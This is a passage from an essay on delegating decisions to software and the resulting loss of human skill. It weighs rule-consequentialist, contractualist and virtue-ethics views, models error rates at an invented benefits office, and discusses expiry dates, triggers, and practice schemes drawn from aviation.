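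Podgorski argues in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* that this doesn't solve the problem. He imagines a device that produces endless good if 90 per cent of people follow a rule to do a jumping jack at noon, and another that destroys the universe if anyone does one while fewer than 90 per cent follow the rule. Hooker's test would favour the rule because of its effects at 90 per cent, even if following it in the actual world would destroy the universe. Podgorski thinks the same problem affects any theory that determines what one person should do by evaluating worlds that differ from ours in more than that person's actions. He includes Korsgaard's reading of Kant, because a device could also make a maxim succeed or fail once everyone adopted it.

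The examples are fanciful, but a caseworker could face a similar problem. Suppose the best code of rules requires everyone to decide some claims by hand, because an office with many skilled people can keep running if it loses its software. If none of her colleagues practise, and one skilled person is too few to run the office, her practice may only make families wait longer.

Podgorski allows that imagined worlds can help us assess institutions, as long as we don't assume that individuals may always act as the ideal institution would require. This weakens his objection to using Hooker's test for delegation rules, because a manager can give everyone time to practise. But she can't make her successors do the same. A rule that would work well if every generation kept practising might work badly if the next manager cancels practice to clear a backlog, so the office should judge the rule by what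 later managers are likely to do.

Perl's *Solving the ideal worlds problem* argues that it is a mistake to base morality on what would happen if people behaved differently. Perl still wants to account for benefits that depend on many people acting together. A sheriff who frames an innocent man to satisfy a lynch mob may save five lives without destroying public trust in the courts, and no single honest sheriff can create that trust. Perl thinks the value of that trust still helps explain why framing the man is wrong. Having enough people who can check the software seems to be the same kind of benefit.

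Perl's solution is to credit rules with goods that actually exist, so devices that never go off would no longer matter. Roughly, the good of fair trials counts in favour of rules that treat fair trials as right and framing people as wrong. Similarly, the errors that practised caseworkers actually catch could count in favour of rules that require practice.

Perl's account of what makes a rule right may be better, but it is easier to apply to a rule with a long record than to a new one. If the good and bad that a rule will eventually do also count, the managers still have to predict them when they adopt it.

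### The complaint of those who inherit the rule

If we add up benefits across generations, large gains for early users could outweigh serious harm to a few later ones. Contractualists instead ask whether everyone could accept the rules. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement.

A third-generation claimant could complain that she never agreed to the delegation rule and that, unlike the people who adopted it, she has nobody to turn to when the software is wrong. First-generation claimants could complain that practice would delay their claims to protect somebody else. On the invented values above, the first generation loses 2 points if practice begins at the start, and the third loses 6 if there is no practice. If these values reflect what typical individuals gain and lose,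 the later claimant has the stronger complaint. Starting practice in the second generation might satisfy both, since that generation would lose only 1 point.

Harsanyi (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) imagined people choosing rules without knowing any specific facts about themselves. If they also didn't know which generation they belonged to, they would have a reason to avoid a rule that left the third generation with almost nothing.

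Scanlon points out that an obligation can be a burden even if nobody ever has to act on it. In an example that Perl quotes, someone in a desert who must feed any needy stranger has to allow for this whenever she shops, even if no stranger comes. Practice is a similar burden, because the office has to spend time on it even if the software never fails. But losing the skill can also be a burden while the software works, because an office that can't run without the software is in a weaker bargaining position when the supplier raises the price.

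Whether the later claimant's complaint succeeds depends on what else she inherits. Mulgan asks us to imagine justifying our moral outlook to people in "broken futures", where basic resources have become scarce. Those who adopted the software would have a good defence if it had paid families quickly and accurately for decades and their successors could relearn the work before anyone went hungry. Their defence would be much weaker if they left their successors with neither the skill nor a working system when they could have preserved the skill cheaply.

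Because of Parfit's non-identity problem, later people may have no complaint against the rule they live under. A policy that lasts for generations can affect who meets whom, so the people alive under one rule might never have been born under another. A contractualist can answer that the complaint belongs to whoever ends up in a certain position, such as someone whose claim is refused when nobody can check the decision. The office can know what that person could object to without knowing who she will be.

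### When losing moral judgment is bad in itself

So far, the skill has mattered because somebody may need it. Virtue ethicists, who put good character at the centre of morality, can object to losing it even if nobody ever needs it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea of moral deskilling. According to *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023), Vallor understands a moral skill as a trained ability to judge what a situation calls for. Virtue also requires the motivation to act on that judgment reliably and for good reasons. People develop moral skills by seeing good examples and practising in real situations.

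Vallor applies this to soldiers. She argues that they can't acquire military virtues in a classroom or a simulator, and that people who supervise autonomous weapons need more experience and practical wisdom than the weapons have. If machines do the fighting, it is unclear how future supervisors would get that experience. Bainbridge makes a similar argument about plant operators, but it concerns technical skill rather than moral judgment.

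Caseworkers in a benefits office also make moral judgments. Suppose a woman misses a deadline because her son is in hospital, and the law lets a caseworker excuse the delay for a good reason. By deciding such cases, the caseworker learns to notice what a form leaves out. If software decided them just as fairly, families would lose nothing, but the caseworker would no longer exercise that judgment. Ferdman's *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem* takes the Aristotelian view that losing valuable human capacities makes people's lives go worse. Ferdman includes intellectual, social, creative and physical capacities, as well as the capacity to will.

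Vallor's *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* goes further and concludes that the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's moral and intellectual improvement. By that standard, the office's rule could be wrong even if the software never failed. That conclusion is hard to accept without qualification, because a family waiting for money could reasonably object if the office kept a slower or less accurate process for the sake of its caseworkers' character.

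Moral deskilling also matters for the other theories. Voinea, Landes and Uszkai cite Vallor's point that applying Kant's principle or a utilitarian rule takes "considerable interpretive effort" and attention to what matters morally in the situation. People who had lost the ability to do this would be worse at deciding whether to keep delegating, whichever theory they used.

Hovd doubts that people lose moral judgment so easily, because they don't acquire it only at work. His example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing troops to try to stop the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Thompson's family valued integrity and opposed racism, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd thinks this upbringing could have prepared him to supervise autonomous weapons too. He adds that if only war could teach military virtue, civilians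 would have no basis for overseeing an army, and few modern soldiers would see enough war to learn it.

One man's biography can't show how much of his judgment came from his upbringing and how much from military experience. Hovd's general point still seems plausible, and a caseworker could learn compassion and fairness outside the office. But she would also need to know enough about benefit claims to recognise an unfair refusal. Hovd accepts that people may need to learn new practical skills to apply their character to a new situation. He thinks moral deskilling is more likely to come from changes in what institutions can do than from changes in individuals' characters. For example, the benefits office might employ kind people but give them no way to make an exception.

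Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can responsibly use systems they don't fully understand if they have good judgment and know enough about what the systems do. They also suggest treating judgment as a finite resource. If it is finite, software that handled routine claims might leave caseworkers more attention for difficult ones. That would help people who already have good judgment, but newcomers would still have to acquire it. Wood and Rebera call for training that develops it.

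There is very little evidence about how often moral deskilling happens. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature. ANU's *TWCF Project Description*, a plan for research on moral skill, argues that society can't wait for a study that follows people over many years. It proposes testing the theory with philosophical analysis and the theory's factual claims with social psychology experiments.

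### Does self-defeat refute a theory?

A moral theory that recommends a self-undermining rule may not be wrong. Parfit studied a related problem, in which people follow a theory successfully and thereby do worse by the theory's own standards. *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) illustrates it with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners must each choose whether to betray the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both betray, each serves seven. If only one betrays, he goes free and his partner serves ten. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so a theory of self-interest recommends betrayal to both. If both follow it, each serves six more years than if they had both stayed silent. Parfit called such a theory directly collectively self-defeating.

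The same thing can happen to one person over time. In another of Fullhart's examples, a 20-year-old Russian nobleman supports left-wing causes but knows he will be right-wing by 60. If he acts on his current preferences each time, he will give $50,000 to the left and later $50,000 to the right. The donations cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both.

The three generations of caseworkers differ because the first generation gets 10 instead of 8 without practice, so it does better by its own standards, while the third does worse as a result. A self-undermining rule can therefore transfer benefits from later people to earlier ones without being self-defeating for everyone who follows it. If all three generations want the highest total, however, choosing only for the current generation defeats their shared aim, because the total is 21 instead of 24.

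Parfit argued that the best theory of morality could not be directly collectively self-defeating. But Fullhart argues that self-defeat alone is no reason to reject any theory of what we ought to do, because such a theory can still be consistent, guide people's actions and provide a standard for criticising them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, the theory of self-interest gives each prisoner clear advice and can explain why both would have preferred a different outcome.

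Even if Fullhart is right, his argument is a weaker defense of a delegation rule than of a moral theory. A moral theory might be true even if following it had bad results, but an office adopts a delegation rule to get claims decided well, so it counts against the rule if it eventually prevents this. That doesn't settle whether adopting the rule was a mistake, because the office might gain a good deal before then and replace the rule in time.

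What an office should do now about delegating decisions may depend on whether it will keep its staff in practice later. Fullhart discusses a professor who is the best person to comment on a student's paper but knows that, if he agrees, he won't do it on time. Actualists think he should decline, because agreeing would in fact turn out worse than refusing. Possibilists think he should agree, because the best thing he could do is agree and then do the work. An office that knows it will cancel practice whenever a backlog builds up faces a similar choice. A possibilist would say it should delegate and keep practising, while an actualist might say it should go on deciding claims by hand.

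## How can a policy be assessed over its whole life?

An office can treat its caseworkers' skill as a stock that delegation reduces and practice rebuilds. Gan and Gan model next year's ability to check the system as what remains of this year's plus what new practice and training add. Given a rate of skill loss, the office can estimate the errors a delegation rule will let through each year and add them up over the policy's life.

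### Twenty years at the benefits office

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefits office decides 1,000 claims a year, and its caseworkers make 80 errors when they decide every claim by hand. It buys software that decides all the claims, and the caseworkers review the results. In an ordinary year the software gets 4 per cent of claims wrong. In one year in ten, perhaps because the law has changed, it gets 60 per cent wrong.

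Let s be the reviewers' skill, from 0 to 1. They catch a share 0.5s of the errors in an ordinary year and 0.8s in a failure year, when the mistakes are more glaring. The expected number of errors that get past them is

0.9 × 40 × (1 − 0.5s) + 0.1 × 600 × (1 − 0.8s) = 96 − 66s

Skill starts at 1 and falls by 20 per cent a year, because nobody decides claims by hand any more.

| Year | Skill | Expected errors | Errors if the year is ordinary | Errors if the software fails |
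|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30 | 20 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 62 | 30 | 354 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 82 | 36 | 499 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 95 | 40 | 593 |
| Settled state | 0 | 96 | 40 | 600 |

The office buys the software if it uses an adoption test, which compares 30 errors a year with 80 for staff alone, but not if it uses a steady-state test, which compares 96 with 80. The two options are much closer when assessed over the whole course. Delegation produces fewer errors than staff alone for seven years, avoiding about 149, but more from the eighth year on, which slowly offsets the gain. Over 20 years, the expected total is 1,594 errors with delegation and 1,600 with staff alone.

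The managers might never notice the turn. Even after the reviewers have lost all their skill, the software lets through at most 40 errors in an ordinary year, half as many as the caseworkers used to make. The office has a 48 per cent chance of going the first seven years without a failure and a 12 per cent chance of going all 20 without one.

Suppose that caseworkers decide a fifth of the claims by hand, and that this holds their skill at 0.8. They make 16 errors on those 200 claims and miss about 35 on the other 800. The total over 20 years is 1,011, far below both alternatives. This arrangement produces about 21 more errors than full delegation in the first year, but its running total is lower by the end of the fifth. The calculation assumes that the caseworkers still decide claims as accurately as they used to. If they made twice as many errors on the claims they decide by hand, the total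 would be 1,331, still the lowest of the three. The calculation leaves out their wages and the time families wait.

The comparison between full delegation and no delegation depends much more on the assumed rate of skill loss. If skill fell by 10 per cent a year instead of 20, full delegation would stay ahead until the fifteenth year and produce 1,340 errors over 20 years. At 30 per cent a year, it would produce 1,700. Nobody has measured the real rate for caseworkers.

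The result is just as sensitive to how often the software fails. If it fails one year in twenty, expected errors are 68 even with no skill at all, so delegation always has fewer expected errors than the caseworkers' 80. The break-even point is one year in fourteen. The office couldn't easily tell from its own records whether its failure rate was above or below that, because the chance of seeing exactly one failure in 20 years is 27 per cent if the true rate is one year in ten and 38 per cent if it is one in twenty.

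### How far ahead to look

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the value of a policy as a sum over time, in which each period's weight is a fixed fraction, called the discount factor, of the previous period's. With a factor of 0, only the immediate effects count, as in an adoption test, and with a factor of 1, every period counts equally. They point out that common measures of fairness in machine learning implicitly use a factor of 0. For example, a bank might check that its software approves older and younger applicants at the same rate, but not whether the loans later help or harm the borrowers.

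A discount rate of 5 per cent a year gives a discount factor of about 0.95, so an error in year 20 counts 0.4 times as much as an error in year one.

| Period and discount rate | Staff alone | Full delegation | A fifth of claims by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, none | 1,600 | 1,594 | 1,011 |
| 20 years, 5% | 1,047 | 980 | 662 |
| 40 years, none | 3,200 | 3,510 | 2,022 |
| 40 years, 5% | 1,441 | 1,452 | 911 |

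A manager who wanted the software could choose 20 years and a 5 per cent discount rate, and an opponent could choose 40 years and no discounting, even if they agreed on all the facts about the software and the staff. But keeping a fifth of the claims by hand gives the best result in every row, so on these numbers the office can choose that option without agreeing on a period or a rate.

Economists routinely discount the future. Card and Smith note that it isn't obvious why moral value should shrink with time, and a family wrongly refused money in year 20 will be just as hungry as one refused this year. They add that people who aren't born yet can't argue for their own interests. But effects are harder to predict the further off they are, so some discounting is hard to avoid in practice.

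The chance that software will be scrapped is a poor reason to discount the distant costs of a delegation rule. Managers might reason that if the software has a 5 per cent chance of being scrapped each year, its distant errors will probably never happen. That would be a good argument for ignoring the distant costs of a photocopier, but the office most needs the skill when the software is scrapped, as the accountants at AccComp found.

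### Averages and minimum standards

Adding up expected errors treats one year with 600 errors as no worse than ten years with 60 each. An appeals team might cope with 60 wrong decisions a year but not with 600.

Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much human skill to maintain alongside it. Over the long run, the organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the best of three checkers and 15.0 per cent with the weakest. But when the checker is out of service, an organisation that relies on the best one misses 41.3 per cent of errors, compared with 23.0 per cent for one that relies on the weakest, because it has kept less skill in reserve. The organisation in the model anticipates the loss of skill and bears the full cost of its errors, but it still keeps a small reserve because that plan has the lowest average cost.

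An organisation could instead commit to a minimum, such as catching at least half of the errors whenever the checker fails. In the model, this adds nothing to the organisation's costs with the two weaker checkers, because it already keeps enough skill to meet the minimum, and about 15 per cent with the best one. The organisation then doesn't need to estimate how often the checker fails, which it can seldom learn from its own history.

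The benefits office would fall below the same minimum in year four. Its reviewers would then catch only 41 per cent of a failing system's errors, compared with 64 per cent if their skill were held at 0.8. Even so, delegation would still have the better expected total, 62 against 80.

### Projecting when a decision should change

In *When Not to Automate* (2026), Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, of the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory, propose a protocol that a company can use before it automates a job. The company first checks that automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent, then scores the job from 0 to 1 on each of four risks. If any score reaches 0.70, or their weighted average reaches 0.60, people keep some or all of the work. The protocol assumes that the scores drift over time.

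| Risk | Assumed change per year | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Losing knowledge that nobody can fully write down | +0.03 | Staff get less practice once AI handles routine cases |
| Becoming less able to withstand failures | −0.02 | AI systems become more reliable |
| Having to restore human oversight under future law | +0.05 | More countries require human oversight |
| Losing trust | 0 | Reputations change slowly |

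To project a score, the company multiplies the yearly change by one, three and five years and adds each result to today's score. The "decision-flip horizon" is the earliest of these dates at which the decision would change. For example, a job with a regulatory score of 0.62 passes today but is projected to reach 0.77 in three years, so the company may automate it now on condition that it reconsiders then. If a job scores 0.75 today for the risk of failures, people keep doing it, but the company can consider automation again in three years, when the projected score is 0.69.

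This is useful because it puts a date on a decision that managers might otherwise never revisit, but the dates are rough. On a straight-line projection, the job in the first example crosses 0.70 after about 19 months, well before its three-year review. The protocol also calls for quarterly reviews of automated jobs, which might catch the change sooner. Straight lines also fit skill loss badly. In the benefits office, expected errors rise by 13 between the first and second years, and a manager who extended that line would expect the software to fall behind in year five instead of year eight.

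Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that the yearly changes come from a consensus among the laboratory's own experts, that they have no results yet from checking the protocol against past decisions, and that their software doesn't yet make the projections. One of the assumed changes may have the wrong sign. The researchers expect the risk from failures to fall partly because manual procedures will help, but only if the company actively maintains those procedures. If nobody practises them, that risk could rise.

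The protocol also includes a warning for processes that have become at least 80 per cent automated, measured by working time, unless regulation requires a human somewhere in the process. This exemption seems unwise, given Green's evidence that required reviewers often can't catch a system's mistakes. A process could be almost entirely automated, with a legally required reviewer who approves everything, and never trigger the warning.

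The company scores features of the job, such as how much experience it takes and how well the procedures are documented. It doesn't find out whether the people who now do the job could manage without the system.

### Switching the system off to test people

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that organisations using high-risk systems should monitor and report their operators' abilities over time, not only at certification. Regular tests without AI help would provide the data. In a simulation, *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) disables AI help at intervals, measures performance, and divides the change by the time between tests. A caseworker who scored 0.80 one year and 0.74 two years later would have a drift of −0.03 a year. An office could use that rate instead of an expert's guess.

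Skill can be tested during ordinary work. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends scheduling periods of human-only work, which both maintain skill and show how much of it is left. The claims in one period may be easier than those in the next, though. Huang and Vishnoi also suggest running the system alone on benchmark tasks, so that the office can compare its performance with that of people working alone.

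Testing oversight skill with planted errors takes more preparation. Gan and Gan would put the errors in files that experts have otherwise verified, and switch off the automated checker. The office must also count the good files that reviewers wrongly reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. A standard score combines the two:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good files rejected)

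Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good files scores about 1.6 if she catches half the errors and 2.9 if she catches 90 per cent.

With 100 bad files and 100 good ones, the standard error of this score is about 0.25, which is small enough to tell those two reviewers apart. But in one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, a period's loss of skill lowers the score by only about 0.12, so an office that tested one person a year could easily miss a steady decline. It would do better to pool the results of many reviewers, use more files or compare tests several years apart.

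A test also covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. If the software fails because of a new law, the reviewers will face claims unlike the ones they practised on. Gan and Gan therefore recommend testing people on the cases they would face if the software failed, as far as the office can anticipate them.

If people perform poorly without the system, that doesn't prove the system caused it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two comparisons that people often confuse. In the first, researchers randomly give or withhold the tool on new cases and measure the difference. This shows how much the tool is helping at that moment, and the difference can be large simply because the tool is good. In the second, they give groups different kinds of practice, wait, and then test everyone without the tool.

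The choice of comparison groups affects what an evaluation can show. In Trattner's invented example, people who practised with AI later score 70 per cent unaided, people who practised without it also score 70, and people who didn't practise score 60. Comparison with the people who didn't practise shows that practising with AI improved skill, and comparison with those who practised without it shows that the improvement was just as large. Testing also gives people practice, so frequent tests can change the skill they measure.

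A study by Trattner and colleagues shows how easily results can stay unclear. In it, 552 American adults practised judging health claims, with or without AI. About eight days later, 474 of them returned and judged new claims without it. The results neither established a difference between two ways of presenting the AI's answers nor showed that the two were practically equivalent. In an earlier part of the study, people did much worse without AI than with it, but they always judged the unassisted claims last, so they may just have been tired.

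Gan and Gan propose a longer trial in which teams receive a checking tool in random order and everyone takes unassisted tests at intervals. On any date, researchers could compare teams that had used the tool for years with teams that had just received it. Because all the teams would be working at the same time, researchers wouldn't mistake a change like the one in Poland's screening programme for a loss of skill. The comparison with teams that have no tool ends once the last team receives it, so researchers would need to spread the rollout over enough time for skills to fade.

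Trattner warns against withholding a tool from real, high-stakes decisions when people would normally be entitled to use it. The benefits office could run its test on closed claims instead, so that no family would lose money because of it.

### Why the review comes too late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about controlling technology. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that society can control a technology in its early stages but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, control is expensive and slow. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

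The benefits office has the same problem. In year four its caseworkers still have half their skill and could go back to deciding claims without much trouble. But the software's expected errors are lower than theirs, and in an ordinary year the managers will count only 30. By year eight the software's expected errors are higher, but the caseworkers have only a fifth of their skill left. Going back would now mean more than 80 errors a year, because that figure is for caseworkers who never stopped deciding claims.

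Delegation can make Collingridge's dilemma worse. He expected people to learn more about a technology's harms over time, but an office whose reviewers are losing the ability to recognise a wrong decision may learn less each year.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real, but that experience since the 1970s shows it is less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Regulators have often controlled the risks of new technologies because the ways they cause harm were already familiar. For example, a new kind of factory may release a pollutant that chemists have understood for decades. Aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but engineers have built in several layers of protection, and the fairly few organisations that run them are competent and learn from one another's failures.

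Skill loss partly fits the first pattern. Bainbridge described it in 1983, so an office that buys software today can foresee the kind of harm, though not its speed. But according to the article, allowing harm to happen first and controlling it later works only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible. Skill loss becomes hard to reverse once experienced staff have retired without teaching anyone.

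Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling, he favoured decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply, and he wanted society to keep several options open even if that was less efficient. Deciding a fifth of claims by hand would do this for the benefits office, but it would also lead to those 21 extra errors in the first year. Genus and Stirling also point out that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but didn't explain how to identify them or how they could influence more powerful interests. Identifying them would be hard at the benefits office, because the families who will need a competent reviewer in year 15 may not have claimed anything yet.

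### Expiry dates and triggers

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma: keep regulation flexible enough to adapt as people learn, or study possible futures early. Expiry dates and triggers help keep regulation flexible, and the calculation for the benefits office is a small example of studying a possible future.

An expiry clause ends the office's permission to use the software on a set date unless someone renews it, which puts the burden on those who want to keep delegating. A review clause is weaker because it only requires someone to look at the rule again, and the permission continues if nobody acts.

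That burden may be light in practice. If the permission expires after ten years, the caseworkers will have about a tenth of their skill left, so the managers will renew it whatever the review finds. After three years, the caseworkers would still have half their skill, so the managers would have a real choice, but the error counts would strongly favour renewal. An early expiry date is therefore most useful if renewal depends on testing the caseworkers without the software as well as on the software's results.

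The office could decide in advance what evidence would make it change course, instead of choosing a date. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out such a method for decisions under deep uncertainty, and *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, 2024) describes how planners have used such methods. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, choose signs to monitor, and set triggers for moving to the next measure. A coastal city might raise its sea wall now and commit to starting work on a flood barrier once the sea has risen by a certain amount. *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* recommends such plans for long-lived, costly investments because they make planners think about how long a decision will last.

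The benefits office might adopt triggers like these:

| What the office monitors | Trigger | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch with the software off | Below 78% | Start retraining and return a fifth of claims to caseworkers |
| Share of wrong decisions in a random sample of the software's claims | Above 8%, the caseworkers' old error rate | Stop automatic decisions on the kinds of claim affected |
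| Number of caseworkers able to teach the job | Fewer than three | Give the software no new kinds of claim until more are ready |

The first trigger has to be well above the minimum capability the office wants to protect, because retraining takes time. In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation loses 10 per cent of its capability in each period, and new training first helps after four periods. To keep capability at 1 or above until then, the organisation must have at least 1.37 when the decline starts. Retraining that begins only after a failure comes too late for the decisions people make before it takes effect.

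Suppose the benefits office wants its reviewers always to catch at least half of a failing system's errors, and retraining takes two years to have any effect. If their catch rate falls by a fifth each year, it must be at least 62.5 per cent when retraining begins. Because the office tests people only once a year, the rate could fall by another fifth before the next test, which raises the trigger to 78 per cent. The reviewers started at 80 per cent, so with skill fading this fast, waiting for a warning is hardly any different from keeping people in practice from the beginning.

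Natural variation can also hide the turning point that a trigger is meant to detect, as a run of mild winters can hide a growing flood risk. Later managers may lower a trigger that has become inconvenient. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* raises the question of who should monitor what, when and for whom. An outside body such as a state auditor might be harder to pressure than the office's own managers, but it would need staff who understand benefit claims.

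The benefits office may also lose the ability to assess its own policy, a problem the coastal city doesn't have, because building a sea wall doesn't make anyone worse at reading a tide gauge. Testing caseworkers without the automated system requires someone who knows the right answers, and if the office has delegated every claim for long enough, it may have nobody left who can mark the test.

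## What keeps the skills alive, and what does it cost?

Practice is the most obvious way to preserve a skill. If some caseworkers had kept deciding claims by hand, the benefits office would still have people who could mark its tests. Aviation authorities already ask airlines to give pilots practice.

### Flying by hand

In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines to allow and encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Pilots should sometimes fly a whole departure or arrival this way, and perhaps an entire flight. The captain decides when it is appropriate, considering the weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

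The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages pilots to practise manual flying on ordinary flights "when feasible" and asks airlines to assess carefully when to allow it. It also asks airlines to track how far flights stray from their usual precision, so they can weigh the benefits of practice against the drawbacks. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

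Neither document is binding, though US rules do require airlines to train pilots in some hand-flown manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall.

Some evidence suggests that practice helps maintain skills. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did, and long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. The researchers didn't assign the pilots to their routes, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

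The kind of practice also matters. In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General describes a test of 30 experienced pilots using only basic instruments. Although 80 per cent said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, the group's average scores on different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the FAA's standard of 4. Steering by hand while following a computer's guidance may do little to maintain the navigation and diagnosis skills that Casner and colleagues found weakest.

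The FAA has struggled to find out whether airlines follow its advice. The Inspector General reported that the FAA had no way to tell how often pilots flew by hand. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited analysed their own data on autopilot use, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. In 2020 the FAA proposed surveying airlines about their response to an earlier alert on hand flying, because it had identified no other source for the information.

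Pilots do little hand flying at the airlines that have measured it. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), by the Pan-American aviation safety group RASG-PA, gives an average of less than five minutes a flight at three large airlines. Airlines seem to know less about how well their pilots do it. In a survey of just over 20 airlines, reported in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), 30 per cent admitted having limited knowledge of their pilots' hand-flying skill.

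Monitoring can also discourage practice. Airlines check flight data for unusual deviations, and survey respondents said that pilots avoid hand flying because they fear their deviations will show up in the data. RASG-PA therefore asks airlines to accept more variation from crews who are practising, which means that practice involves less exact flying as well as training time.

### Showing people what they hand over

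Software could also encourage people to do more of the work themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 704 adults in Britain in August 2026. Participants practised ten fraction problems, then solved six more without help. Four of the five groups could use an AI assistant during practice. It gave guidance by default, and the full answer only if they explicitly asked for it.

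After each problem, two of these groups received a short feedback message that described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. It also prompted them to notice how well they understood the next problems. Two groups, one of which also received the feedback, earned points for effort. A correct answer earned ten points if they had asked for no more than guidance, but only one if they had asked for the full answer.

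| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47). It also raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half, compared with AI users who got no feedback (odds ratio 1.51). The second result is uncertain, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.98, which would mean no benefit, to 2.33.

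The two groups that used AI with feedback averaged about 66 per cent on the test, almost the same as the group that practised without AI. There may have been little harm for feedback to prevent, since the group with only AI did not do significantly worse than the group without it. The points made people use the assistant less but did not improve their scores, so discouraging AI use may not be enough to make people learn.

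Feedback adds little work, since the software writes the messages and users spend little time reading them. But the experiment lasted one session, and a caseworker with a long queue might soon stop reading messages about her habits. The main alternative is a tool that withholds answers, like the guided tutor in the Turkish school. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners, and other research suggesting that people find ways around such limits.

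### Tests that people don't expect

A rehearsed test can make people look more skilled than they are. The FAA warns that many required hand-flying exercises are so familiar that they may not show pilots' true skill. It recommends adding surprises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. The Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study that found that what pilots learn from rehearsed emergencies may not carry over well to real flights. One pilot who conducts evaluations told the auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot "as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake.

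The benefits office could plant unannounced errors in its reviewers' ordinary work. If it added two wrong refusals a day, a caseworker who normally sees about one real error a week would have one to find every few hours. That might reduce complacency as well as measure it. At ten minutes a file, reviewing the planted cases would take 20 minutes of her day, and someone else would need the time and skill to invent convincing mistakes.

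Reviewers may learn to recognise planted files instead of wrong decisions, and the office must make sure no planted refusal reaches a family. Planted errors also exercise oversight skill more than fallback skill. If managers punish every miss, reviewers may start rejecting sound decisions to protect themselves, much as pilots avoid hand flying to keep mistakes out of their flight data.

### Reserving work for people

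Suppose the office has ten caseworkers and reserves a fifth of its claims for them to decide by hand. It could put two caseworkers in a unit that handles only those claims, or have all ten handle them one day a week.

The unit would keep two experts who could teach, mark tests and run the most urgent payments during an outage. The other eight, who review the software's decisions, would get no practice. Rotation would give every reviewer some practice, though one day a week may be too little for a newcomer. *Flying the Needles* recommends a form of rotation for pilots, who would move more often between long-haul and short-haul flying. The office could also combine the two by keeping a permanent pair of experts and giving everyone else short placements. A unit of one would be fragile, as AccComp found when its only accountant with outside training left.

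The office also has to choose which claims to reserve for people. If people get only the claims the software can't settle, newcomers never see an ordinary one. A random fifth would give them a representative mix and let managers compare people with the software on similar claims. Newcomers could start with the simpler claims in that fifth, while a senior colleague checks their decisions.

Managers probably need to assign this work rather than make it optional. According to Halldale, a respondent to the airline survey said less experienced pilots practise hand flying less than experienced ones, although they have more to learn. Assigning work to juniors takes up senior staff's time and makes families wait longer for a decision. Both effects appear in this year's figures, while the benefit may not appear until the experienced staff retire.

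### When practice gives someone worse service

If the system does better than people, any case that someone handles alone for practice may turn out worse. Suppose AI raises the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds an adenoma by 8 percentage points, about the average in the trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If a clinic's doctors do 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI to stay in practice, they will find an adenoma in eight fewer patients on average.

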